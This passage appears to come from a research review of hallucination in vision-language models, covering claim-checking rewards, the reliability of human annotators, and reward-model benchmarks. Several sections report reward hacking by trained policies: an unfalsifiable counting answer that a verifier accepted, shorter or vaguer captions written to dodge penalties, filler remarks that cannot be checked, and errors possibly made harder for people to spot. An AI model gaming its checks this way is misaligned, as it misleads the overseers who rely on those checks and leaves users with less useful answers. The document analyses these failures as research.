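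An accuracy above 80% may still be too low for a reward. The checker wrongly flagged about 17% of the true claims. Most of its flags were still right because false claims are common in the benchmark. Suppose a policy makes 100 claims, only 10 of them false, and the checker errs at the same rates. It would catch 8 of the false claims and flag about 16 of the true ones, so two out of three penalties would fall on accurate statements. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because fewer of its claims are false. It may also partly explain why PERCEVAL's penalty had to be mild. The benchmark also excludes the claims that the annotators disputed, which are presumably among the hardest.

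The errors also follow a pattern. Most of the misclassified image samples that the researchers examined involved small or partly hidden objects or subtle differences in attributes. In all media, claims about relations were the hardest to judge and claims about objects the easiest. A vote among three models does not help when all three miss the same object, a limit Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem arises when a reward model shares the policy's weaknesses. Min and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter policy, for example, had a checker of the same size, built on the same model.

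Giving the checker reference captions, as Fact-RLHF does for its reward model, helps here too. In a test in *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro checked 160 captions and found 1.52 hallucinations per caption with a human-written reference, compared with 0.97 without one. Three experts checked about 300 of the labels Gemini made with the reference and found 87% of them correct.

Checking is also expensive, at about $0.12 per sample for the full OmniHallu pipeline. At that price, scoring the roughly 250,000 answers in LLaVA-RLHF's reinforcement learning would cost $30,000, far more than Sun and colleagues paid for their human comparisons. A small trained verifier that sends only the uncertain third of samples to the full pipeline lowers the cost to about $0.05 per sample.

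### Saying less, and saying what nobody can check

A checker can find fault only with what an answer asserts. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, split captions into claims and score them for both

correctness = true claims / all claims, and
coverage = reference facts mentioned / all reference facts.

Suppose the reference caption lists 20 facts. A caption that makes three safe claims, all true and all on the list, scores 1.00 for correctness and 0.15 for coverage. A caption that makes 20 claims, 18 of them true, and mentions 16 of the facts scores 0.90 for correctness and 0.80 for coverage. A reward for correctness alone favours the first caption, though almost anyone would find the second more useful.

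The coverage score did not prevent this. Without a rule on length, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL learned to write captions 38% shorter than before training, and its score on a test of correctness and completeness fell from 43.3 to 39.0. The researchers then withheld part of the reward from any caption less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Captions became about 55% longer than before training, and the test score rose to 52.0. The length rule seems to account for most of the improvement, because the model still scored 51.8 on the test when trained with the rule but without the coverage score.

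Policies also learn to write things that a checker cannot mark wrong. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two open models, describes a policy that answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which a carelessly designed verifier accepted. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the policy filled its captions with remarks such as that three stone blocks evoke "a sense of calm and tranquility". They stopped this by giving credit only for things that a person could point to in the picture, though they acknowledge that sensible inferences then earn less than they should.

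*ClaimDiff-RL* discourages vagueness by lowering the reward when a caption uses phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" more often than an allowance based on its length. The deduction does not depend on whether the image is clear, so it could also penalize the admission that a café sign is too blurred to read, which reinforcement learning was supposed to encourage.

### Where human judgment comes back in

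Checking a claim against the image can show that it is false, but not how much the error matters compared with leaving something out. In the main method of *ClaimDiff-RL*, a judge lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image, and grades the errors by severity. The reward then depends on how much more the severe errors count.

| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
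|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Which row is best depends on what readers want from a caption, not on anything in the images. A doctor and a shopper would probably choose differently. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) involves a similar choice. It uses a language model to turn human-written captions into checklists of visual facts, in which a colour, material or count carries twice the weight of an object's presence.

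Checking claims against the image covers only part of what makes an answer good, since it doesn't measure usefulness or tone. When Ye and colleagues removed their reward for clear and fluent writing, correctness improved slightly, but the captions became almost twice as long and did much worse in a benchmark that ranks captions by pairwise comparison. Their fluency reward comes from a language model, and GLM-4.1V's training likewise used a separate reward model for fluency and for following instructions. ByteDance used human preferences for Seed1.5-VL's open-ended answers.

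People also supply the labels used to test whether a checker works. Jin and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label their test of error types, then asked three annotators to review 100 samples. By majority vote, the annotators accepted 86%. They disagreed mostly about the type of error, such as whether a wrong number was a misreading or a miscalculation. OmniHallu's small verifier learned directly from human labels, and its score fell from 78.9 to 74.2 without them. Without the reward for agreeing with the larger models, it fell to 71.6.

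Pang and colleagues use human judgment in a third way, to set the size of the penalty. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one loses an amount proportional to 1 − a, where a is the share of volunteers who judged that item correctly. The penalty is therefore largest for the errors people are most likely to miss. Across three models, this raised accuracy on the elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 points compared with a reward for correctness alone.

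They then showed ten people 100 false sentences from each version of one model. People spotted 70% of the untrained model's errors, 60% after training on correctness alone, and 77% after training with the weighted penalty. Training on correctness alone made the model more accurate, but its remaining errors were harder to spot. The model may have learned to hide its errors, or training may have removed the obvious ones first.

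## How reliable and how costly human judgments of hallucination are

Reward models and DPO learn from people's choices between answers, and researchers test claim checkers against people's labels, so all of these methods depend on how well people notice false statements about a picture. Sun and colleagues describe the LLaVA-RLHF annotators in an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper.

### The workers behind LLaVA-RLHF

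They hired 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and chose them with a five-question test. Five questions are too few to reliably separate careful workers from careless ones. If workers had to get all five right, and the questions were as hard as ordinary comparisons, a worker who is right 65% of the time would pass 12% of the time, and one who is right 81% of the time would fail about two times out of three.

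The workers contributed very unequal amounts.

| Worker | Items labelled |
|---|---|
| Least active | 30 |
| Lower quartile | 81 |
| Median | 278 |
| Upper quartile | 419 |
| Average | About 540 |
| Most active | 4,006 |

At an average of 540 items each, 28 workers would have produced about 15,100 labels, roughly 50% more than the 10,000 comparisons. Some pairs probably received more than one label, or the count includes trial rounds. Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference or say how they resolved disagreements between workers.

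One person supplied 4,006 of the 15,100 labels, over a quarter. If all of them went into the final 10,000 comparisons, that person supplied 40% of the training data. The quartiles imply that the seven most active workers supplied at least 64% of the labels, so the reward model learned largely from a handful of people. A model can learn one worker's habits, such as forgiving wrong colours, more easily than the mixed habits of a crowd, because one worker's habits are more consistent.

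### What a comparison cost

In the main text, Sun and colleagues report that the 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. In the appendix, they report $5,000 including trials, or 50 cents each. The trials may account for the $2,000 difference, though the paper doesn't state this. Spread over all 15,100 labels, $5,000 comes to 33 cents per label.

The hourly pay is unknown because the time per comparison was not reported. To earn $15 an hour, a worker would have to finish each comparison in two minutes at 50 cents, or in 72 seconds at 30 cents. In one of the published examples, the two answers total about 150 words, which take more than half a minute just to read. Low pay per comparison gives workers a reason to skim, and the easiest step to skip is checking the answers against the picture.

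MM-RLHF's annotation was much more careful, but it may not have cost much more per pair. Zhang and colleagues' annotators took six to eight minutes to rank four long answers, or 60 to 80 seconds for each of the six pairs. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about €15 an hour to mark hallucinations in answers about images. At that rate, an MM-RLHF pair would cost €0.25 to €0.33. However, six pairs from one ranking contain less information than six separate judgments, because ranking A above B and B above C already implies a preference for A over C.

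Machine checking with the full OmniHallu pipeline costs 12 cents per sample, so checking both answers in a pair would cost 24 cents, about half the price of a human comparison in LLaVA-RLHF. The cost of human labels becomes a serious obstacle mainly at larger scale or with repeated labelling. At 50 cents a label, 100,000 pairs with three labels each would cost $150,000.

### What 69% agreement means

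On a held-out set of comparisons, the workers agreed with each other 69% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 69% is well short of reliable. To estimate how often a single worker is right, suppose that every pair has one better answer, that each worker picks it with the same probability p, and that the workers err independently. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

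p² + (1 − p)² = 0.69.

The left side equals (1 + (2p − 1)²) / 2, so (2p − 1)² = 0.38 and p ≈ 0.81. On these assumptions, about one label in five is wrong, and even a reward model that always picked the better answer would match only about 81% of the labels.

Each assumption is doubtful, and changing it changes the result.

| Assumption | Share of correct choices that fits 69% agreement |
|---|---|
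| All pairs are equally hard and workers err independently | 81% |
| Workers are always right on 38% of pairs and guess on the rest | 69% |
| On 20% of pairs, all workers miss the same error and choose wrongly | 59% |
| On 40% of pairs neither answer is better, and workers pick at random | 90% of the remaining pairs |
| One of the two workers is right 95% of the time | 71% for the other worker |

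Pairs surely differ in difficulty, since a truck on an empty street is easier to notice than the position of a cat's paws. If workers do at least as well as chance on every pair and still err independently, their average accuracy must lie between 69% and the 81% given by the simple calculation.

Shared mistakes are the more worrying possibility because they raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Pang and colleagues' volunteers missed or were slow to find 39% of the false statements that the researchers sorted by difficulty. If most workers overlook the same false detail and the answer containing it reads better, they will agree on that answer.

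Ties push the estimate the other way, because there is no correct choice between two answers that are equally good overall. Sun and colleagues' evaluation suggests that ties are common. When three evaluators compared answers from the fine-tuned model and from LLaVA-RLHF, they scored 41 of 96 pairs as ties for the 7-billion-parameter models and 36 of 96 for the 13-billion-parameter ones. The training pairs came from a single model answering the same question twice, so they may have been even harder to tell apart. Disagreement on such pairs does little harm because neither answer is better, but the reward model still learns a baseless preference from those labels.

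Sun and colleagues do not state whether the 69% is for the question about hallucinations, the one about helpfulness or the overall winner. Agreement about hallucinations alone, which matters most here, could be higher or lower.

Extra labels could correct some of the errors. If workers err independently and are right 81% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time. If they guess on 62% of the pairs, a majority vote leaves accuracy at 69%. Three labels per pair would not reveal which case applies, because all three workers would agree on 53.5% of pairs in both. With four labels, all four workers would agree on 43% of pairs in the first case and 46% in the second. Comparing some of the labels with careful expert judgments would be a more direct test.

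### A contradictory example for workers

In the worked example about a cat on a couch, the label favours Response 1 but the explanation supports Response 2. Response 1 gets the position of the cat's front paws wrong, while Response 2 discusses the comfort of the couch and doesn't mention the paws.

The label is probably a typing error. The paper's diagram of the training method uses shortened versions of the same two answers, and there the annotator prefers the one about the comfort of the couch, which matches the explanation. Whoever prepared the example may have swapped the order of the answers without changing the label.

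The released materials do not show which version the workers saw. Sun and colleagues' project page lists the file of 10,000 comparisons but does not reprint or correct the examples. Hugging Face, which hosts the file, lists it at about 9,420 rows. If the file leaves out the 500 comparisons held out for validation, that would account for most of the missing rows.

A worker who read the contradictory version might have ignored it or concluded that paw positions don't matter. One faulty example among several is unlikely to explain much of the 31% disagreement. Correcting it creates a smaller problem, because Response 2 then wins in all three published examples. Workers could learn to favour the second answer, which would affect the training data unless the order of the answers was random.

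### Agreement in other studies

Other projects that ask people to compare text with images or video report higher-looking figures, but they measure different things.

| Project | What people judged | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Which of two answers is better | 69% raw agreement |
| Video captions, 2023 | Errors in paragraphs, sentences and words | Krippendorff's alpha from 0.56 to 0.78 |
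| VPAC-Bench, 2026 | What stage an activity in a photo has reached | 86% raw agreement, Cohen's kappa of 0.72 |
| VHILT, 2024 | Whether an answer hallucinates, and how | Workers kept only if over 90% accurate |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which annotators give the same label. Kappa corrects this for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's version estimates Pₑ from how often each annotator uses each label. If both call 90% of the answers hallucinated, they will agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them.

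Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a text-only study of Persian idioms, two native speakers labelled the outputs of several language models as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0% of the outputs from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, but kappa was 0.58 for Qwen3 and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply chance agreement of about 86% for Qwen3 and 47% for GPT-4.1. Qwen3 hallucinated so often that two annotators could agree on most of its outputs without distinguishing well between the labels.

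*FFE-Hallu* also reports that stronger models produced more borderline cases, in which the expressions were plausible but subtly wrong. If the same is true of answers about images, people will find it harder to agree as models improve. LLaVA-RLHF's workers judged an early model, whose errors were often crude.

#### Paragraphs, sentences and words

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement. It is

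α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, and it can treat some disagreements as larger than others. On a five-point scale, for example, a 1 against a 5 can count for more than a 4 against a 5.

Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, had three graduate students look for factual errors in machine-written video captions. They chose students over crowd workers because earlier studies had found relatively low agreement among crowd workers. The students rated each paragraph from 1 to 5, marked each sentence as containing an error or not, and then marked the wrong words. Liu and Wan checked the work repeatedly and accepted it only from annotators who passed every check.

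| Level | Alpha, videos of everyday activities | Alpha, cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| Sentence | 0.647 | 0.766 |
| Word | 0.564 | 0.688 |

Liu and Wan attribute the low figure for words to greater uncertainty and ambiguity. That is plausible, since people can agree that a sentence is wrong but disagree about which words make it wrong. But the scales also differ, since the paragraph ratings give partial credit for near misses and the other two levels allow only yes or no.

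Alpha also falls when one label is rare. In the activity captions, about 53% of sentences but only 14% of words contained errors. If each student marked errors at roughly these rates, raw agreement was about 82% for sentences and 90% for words, although alpha was lower for words (0.564) than for sentences (0.647). Even the students' word-level alpha is well above the workers' chance-corrected agreement in LLaVA-RLHF, which is about 0.38 if each answer was equally likely to win.

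#### Evidence in photographs

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VPAC-Bench, a benchmark of photographs of activities in progress. Annotators use only the image to decide, for example, whether a tool has already touched an object. Two annotators labelled each of 120 examples and agreed 86% of the time on average.

Dai and colleagues calculated kappa with chance agreement fixed at 0.50 rather than estimated from the labels, arguing that each image poses a choice between two stages. Their 86% raw agreement therefore gives a kappa of (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72, and the same formula turns LLaVA-RLHF's 69% into 0.38. This makes the gap look larger than 86% against 69% but adds no information, because with chance fixed at 0.50, kappa is only a rescaling of raw agreement.

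The 86% is also an average over several kinds of label, and a chance agreement of 0.50 does not suit all of them. Chance agreement could be lower for the labels with more than two options, and higher for any that have one option that applies to nearly every photo. With 120 examples, the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.60 to 0.84.

#### Accuracy against a reference

For the VHILT dataset, Rani, Rawte and colleagues (2024) used a stricter screening test than LLaVA-RLHF's. Four in-house annotators first labelled 2,000 examples based on news photographs. The researchers then hired Mechanical Turk workers and kept only those who matched more than 90% of the in-house labels in a pilot task.

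This figure measures accuracy against a reference, not agreement between workers. Two workers who are each 90% accurate and err independently would agree on 82% of yes/no questions (0.9² + 0.1²). The figure describes only the screening, and the researchers do not report how often workers agreed on the finished labels. The screening also favours workers who share the in-house team's conventions, including any mistakes, and the team left out rare types of hallucination. Rani and colleagues adjusted the pay over several rounds, because low pay puts workers off and high pay attracts spammers, but they do not give the final rate.

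#### How the choice of items changes agreement

Agreement between annotators depends on the material as well as on the people. Mickus and colleagues had about 12 annotators in each of four languages mark hallucinated passages in 20,000 answers about images, with three annotators per answer. After a briefing and practice items, each annotator handled about 1,250 items over a month. Agreement was highest on answers that people had written with a deliberate error, lower on answers that a model had preselected as likely to contain hallucinations, and lowest on randomly chosen answers from vision-language models.

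The people who wrote the deliberate errors put one type of hallucination in each answer. A model's own answers can have several errors, a doubtful one, or none, so a benchmark of planted errors will tend to overstate how well people agree when they judge real output.

Because hallucination rates differed between the three sources, Mickus and colleagues used a version of alpha with fixed chance agreement to measure whether annotators agreed that an answer hallucinates at all. With two labels, this version reduces to 2Pₒ − 1, the same formula as in VPAC-Bench. They measured agreement on the type of hallucination with the standard alpha, and agreement on its location by the overlap of the marked text.

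In one of their examples, all three annotators agreed that an answer contained a hallucination but disagreed about which words to mark. A French question asks what the black sheep in a photo is doing, and a model answers that it is grazing with its head lowered. One annotator marked the whole answer, another about two-thirds of its characters and the third just over half. The average overlap between two annotators, measured as the text both marked divided by the text either marked, was only 0.59. Methods that train on particular words, such as the segment corrections of Yu and colleagues, have to decide where a hallucination begins and ends, though a correction at least shows what the annotator thinks the text should say.

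Judgments also depend on how the instructions define hallucination. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark any factual claim that the image cannot confirm, and to leave expressions of uncertainty unmarked. LLaVA-RLHF's workers could also count real-world knowledge as support. A true claim that the image cannot confirm, such as the year a landmark opened, would therefore be a hallucination under the first set of instructions but probably not under the second.

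### Do annotators look at the picture?

A worker can choose between two answers without studying the image, by picking the one that sounds more careful or complete. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) says that little is known about the mental processes behind the pairwise choices used for preference training. Earlier eye-tracking work for such training mostly recorded people reading text.

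Their own experiment is fairly close to LLaVA-RLHF's task, but it reverses the roles of text and image. Thirty people each saw 60 text prompts and chose which of two AI-generated images they preferred for each one. A choice took 11.0 seconds on average. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds, so they spent well under half of the time looking at the images. In the last second before deciding, their gaze shifted towards the image they chose.

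Participants reported low confidence in about 10 of their 60 choices. They switched between the images more often when making those choices, at 0.38 times per second compared with 0.31 when confidence was high. The number of switches distinguished confident from less confident choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. Recording such signals could help researchers give less weight to doubtful comparisons, but 66% accuracy is too low to safely discard individual labels on that basis.

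For hallucination, it would be useful to measure how often annotators look from a claim in the text to the part of the image it describes. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not analyse which regions of the images people looked at, and their task had no answers to check.

An eye-tracking study, *AiR* (2020), gives some idea of the errors people make even when they do look. In it, 20 people answered questions about images after seeing each image for three seconds. They were right only 77.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points, even though the researchers had removed ambiguous questions and verified that each remaining one had a single correct answer. Annotators can normally look for longer than three seconds, but those who are paid per item have a reason not to.

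Madinei and colleagues' experiment with captions that mention people who are not in the image provides the most direct evidence on how closely human judges attend to false statements. An invented person made human judges less likely to choose a caption, but the effect was much weaker than for model judges. People may have overlooked the invented person, or noticed and not minded much. Clearer instructions can help only in the second case, by making people care more about the error.

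Evidence that human labelers favor longer or more fluent answers is similarly indirect. Models trained with RLHF write longer answers, but this could come from a bias in the human labels or from a reward model that learned length as a shortcut. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the longer of two answers won. Anyone could count this in the released comparisons, but the count would have to be limited to pairs of equally accurate answers, because a longer answer may also win by being more helpful.

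### Labels made with a machine's help

Showing annotators a model's opinion, as ByteDance did for Seed1.5-VL, may help them find errors they would otherwise miss. ByteDance found that this made their judgments more consistent, but consistency can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two annotators would normally agree on 69% of pairs, and both simply accept the suggestion on 30% of them. If those pairs are typical, agreement rises to 0.30 + 0.70 · 0.69 = 78%, even if the suggestions are no better than the annotators' own choices.

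Researchers who test a model's labels against human judgment hide those labels from the annotators, so that deference to the model doesn't inflate agreement. In *CrossHallu* (2026), which studies hallucinations in English and Arabic text, an expert labelled 180 model responses, seeing only each question, its reference answer and the response. The expert and GPT-4o agreed on 91.1% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.82.

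Neither study measures how much a visible suggestion affects annotators' judgments. To find out, researchers could show the suggestion for a random half of the pairs and have experts judge a sample from both halves. If the suggestions raised agreement between annotators but not agreement with the experts, the annotators would just be deferring to the model.

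## How well reward models recognise hallucinated answers

A reward model can reduce hallucination only if it scores faithful answers above hallucinated ones. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model agreed with the human labels on 65% of 500 held-out comparisons. Some of those labels are wrong, so the model's true accuracy may differ from 65%.

### From 65% agreement to accuracy

Let p be the share of pairs on which the label names the better answer, and q the share on which the reward model picks it. If the two err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

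p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q) = 0.65.

The rate of agreement between workers suggests that p is about 0.81. The equation then becomes 0.62 · q + 0.19 = 0.65, so q ≈ 0.74. By this estimate, the reward model orders about three in four pairs correctly, somewhat fewer than a single worker.

With 500 pairs, the 95% interval for the 65% agreement runs from about 61% to 69%, which puts q between 67% and 81%. Sun and colleagues also used these pairs to decide when to stop training, so 65% is probably a little too high.

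The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. The reward model learned from the same workers' labels, so it probably shares some of their mistakes, which makes its agreement with them overstate its accuracy. The assumption that all pairs are equally hard also matters. The workers' agreement with each other would fit equally well if they were always right on 38% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The reward model could match only half of those guesses, so it would have to be right on 89% of the easy pairs to reach 65% agreement overall. The labels would then contain no information about its accuracy on the hard pairs.

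### Labels below the level of the sentence

LLaVA-RLHF's labels cover whole answers, whereas Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected labels that show where the errors are. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 InstructBLIP descriptions of 4,000 COCO photographs, four for each. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% on example tasks to qualify, marked passages within sentences as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective comment, such as a remark on the vibrancy of city life). They could also mark a passage as unsure, and unmarked words counted as accurate.

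Gunjal and colleagues built reward models from InstructBLIP by replacing its last layer with a classifier. The classifier labels each sentence or marked passage at its last token, so one pass through an answer covers every part. They tested the classifiers on descriptions of 800 images not used in training.

| Unit judged | Accurate or inaccurate | Accurate, inaccurate or analysis |
|---|---|---|
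| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Passage marked by an annotator | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The figures for passages are upper bounds, because the classifier received the annotators' boundaries. New answers have no marked boundaries, so Gunjal and colleagues scored them with the sentence-level model. They chose the version with three classes because the other version gave very high scores to analysis, and so favoured descriptions with a lot of comment and few facts.

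To score an answer of n sentences, they averaged over the model's probabilities pᵢ that each sentence is free of hallucination:

score = −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ,

where lower is better. An answer with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.45, much worse than one with three sentences at 0.8, which scores 0.22. One doubtful sentence therefore weighs heavily. But because the score is an average, adding three safe sentences at 0.95 to the first answer improves it to 0.25 without removing the doubtful sentence.

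Gunjal and colleagues used the reward model's score to choose among answers rather than for reinforcement learning. They had InstructBLIP write 16 or 64 answers to each request and kept the one with the best score. They then had people mark the results for 50 new images and measured the share of words in accurate passages, excluding passages of analysis.

| Model | How the answer was chosen | Accurate words |
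|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Single answer at temperature 0 | 71% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 16 | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 64 | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | Worst of 64 | 53% |
| LLaVA | Single answer at temperature 0 | 80.5% |
| LLaVA | Best of 16 | 83.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Single answer at temperature 0 | 47.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Best of 16 | 70.7% |

When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the share of inaccurate content fell from 29% to 13%, a reduction of 55%. The gap between the best and worst of the 64 is good evidence that the reward model recognises hallucinations, because the same vision-language model wrote both from the same image.

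The reward model also reduced inaccuracy in answers from two models it had not trained on. For LLaVA, the inaccurate share fell by 15%. For mPLUG-Owl, another open vision-language model, Gunjal and colleagues report a reduction of 57%, but their table shows a drop from 52.4% to 29.3%, which is 44%. LLaVA had less to gain because it was already fairly accurate, which they attribute to its training on detailed descriptions.

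Selection at answer time is slow because the model has to write all 64 answers before the user sees one. Writing them in parallel saves time, but every question still takes the same computation. Gunjal and colleagues consider this too much for real use and suggest reinforcement learning with the same reward model as the next step, which would move the extra computation into training. They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the marked passages with a variant of DPO. This gave 83% accurate words with no extra computation per answer, about as good as choosing the best of 16 answers. Treating analysis as an error in that training removed the gain. InstructBLIP tends to end its descriptions with a comment, and they suspect that discouraging the comment made the answers longer and led to new hallucinations.

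### Why a judge can score below 50%

M-HalDetect tests single sentences from one model. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares judges on 1,250 pairs of answers, of which 749 test hallucination, 318 test reasoning and 183 come from general requests. The hallucination pairs come from three existing preference datasets, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V.

GPT-4o-mini judged 34.5% of the 749 hallucination pairs correctly, and Qwen2-VL-7B judged 19.1%. Both did worse than random guessing, which would average 50% and rarely fall outside 46% to 54% on that many pairs.

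This is because of how Li, Wei and colleagues chose the pairs. They had four vision-language models, each with 7 billion parameters, judge every pair in a large pool three times, with the answers in random order. They kept only the 3,785 general and hallucination pairs on which each model's majority verdict was wrong. People then checked these and discarded three quarters of them because the label was wrong or doubtful, the answers differed only in style, the image was poor or the question needed an expert. The remaining 932 pairs have a clear right answer that small models consistently miss.

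Suppose the faithful answer sounds more natural in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and the hallucinated one does in the other 100. A judge that goes only by how answers sound is right on 90% of all the pairs but scores zero on a benchmark made of the 100 exceptions. A judge that compares the answers with the picture does equally well on both sets. A score below 50% therefore means that the judge systematically prefers the wrong answer on these pairs, probably for reasons it shares with the four small models. Such a judge may still be right on most pairs in general. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

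The same effect explains a result that Li, Wei and colleagues found surprising. They had each judge vote several times on a pair and took the majority, which helped GPT-4o but lowered the scores of many open models. Going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Voting amplifies whatever tendency a judge has. If each vote is right 43% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of five is right only 37% of the time. In practice, one model's votes mostly repeat the same mistake, which would explain why the drops were smaller.

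The way the pairs were selected also undermines one of their main conclusions, that judges fail at basic perception more than at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object exists, while the average error on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But the four small models filtered only the general and hallucination pairs, so the reasoning pairs, which came from a separate procedure, were bound to look easier.

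### Scores of current reward models

*Learning What Matters* (April 2026) lists many judges' scores on VL-RewardBench. Its figures for the two GPT models match those that Li, Wei and colleagues published.

| Judge | Hallucination pairs correct | All pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 41.5% |
| MM-RLHF's reward model | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 65.8% |
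| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.7% | 66.3% |
| VL-MDR | 75.2% | 73.1% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8% | 73.0% |
| 32-billion-parameter probe, October 2026 | 81.0% | 72.4% |

VL-MDR, the paper's own reward model, has 7 billion parameters and scores an answer on 21 aspects, such as object location, counting and harmful content. It uses the image and question to choose and weight the three most relevant aspects, and the reward is the weighted sum of the answer's scores on those three. In a smaller ablation with 200,000 training pairs, this design got 70.8% of all pairs right, compared with 64.6% for a reward model with a single score. The researchers had three large vision-language models check every training pair and dropped pairs on which the models disagreed with each other or with the original label.

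The last row comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Its lead over Skywork-VL-Reward is within chance variation of about three points either way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models, and stronger general models would presumably score higher.

A more serious problem is overlap between training and test data. The same October 2026 paper found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs also occur in RLAIF-V's training set. On those pairs, the paper's models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen them. On the remaining pairs, the lead disappeared. Skywork-VL-Reward's training data includes 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. Its 79.8% would be seven to nine points too high if those 83,000 include the shared pairs, if the shared pairs all belong to the hallucination part of the benchmark, and if training on them raised its score on them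 by the same 16 to 20 points. VL-MDR's training data also draws on RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. The October probe was trained on none of these pairs.

### Two broader benchmarks

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 triplets, each with a question about an image, a better answer and a worse one. The best models in February 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the better answer 72% of the time. The benchmark has no category for hallucination. The closest is general correctness, with 623 pairs of long answers, where one is correct and the other has a major factual, visual or reasoning error. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest in this category, at 63.5%, and LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 53.3%.

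For these pairs, two models drawn at random from six answered each request, with no filtering by small models. Three annotators then judged whether each answer was correct and which was better. At first all three agreed on correctness only 61% of the time. Yasunaga and colleagues then told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions and to ignore doubtful cases, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor is water or oil. Unanimous agreement rose to 75%. If annotators err independently, individual accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%.

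Judges did much better on short answers. On 1,200 questions that paired a correct answer with a wrong option or number, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right 87.2% of the time. This supports checking claims one by one, but the gap overstates the benefit because the wrong answers were also easier to spot than the mistakes a strong model makes in a long answer.

One category helps show whether a reward model will encourage guessing. It asks, for example, whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the better answer is that this is unclear. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred "unclear" 94.5% of the time, compared with 20.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and 20.9% for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Reinforcement learning with either of the latter two as the reward model would teach a policy to guess. High scores do not always indicate caution, though. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the same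 recipe produced a 2-billion-parameter reward model that scored 99.8% on this category and an 8-billion-parameter one that scored 18.7%. The smaller model tended to score long answers lower and the larger one tended to score them higher, and the researchers conclude that the category mostly measured this preference for length.

*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan et al., 2025) tests whether a reward model can find faulty steps in a chain of reasoning, using 12,634 questions built on 1,000 worked solutions. In two of its twelve tasks, some steps mention an object that is not in the image or give an object the wrong attribute, and the model must mark each step as sound or faulty. Across the eight tasks that involve marking steps this way, GPT-4o's average F1 was only 62.4%.

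Ruan and colleagues discarded every question that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer without the image, so the questions depend on the image. But they planted errors by changing only some steps of a correct solution, so a faulty step can contradict the text around it, and a reward model could find it without the image by checking the solution for consistency.

### Do reward models use the image?

The most direct test is Li, Wen and colleagues' comparison of reward models with and without images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) supplies a better way to express its result than a difference in accuracy. The paper measures how much of a model's accuracy survives without the image, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

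retention = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c),

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of guessing. The correction can change the picture completely. Without images, a 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK, the test of basic visual skills, and 85% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with figures. After correction the figures were 27% and 66%, so the two benchmarks depend on the image to very different degrees.

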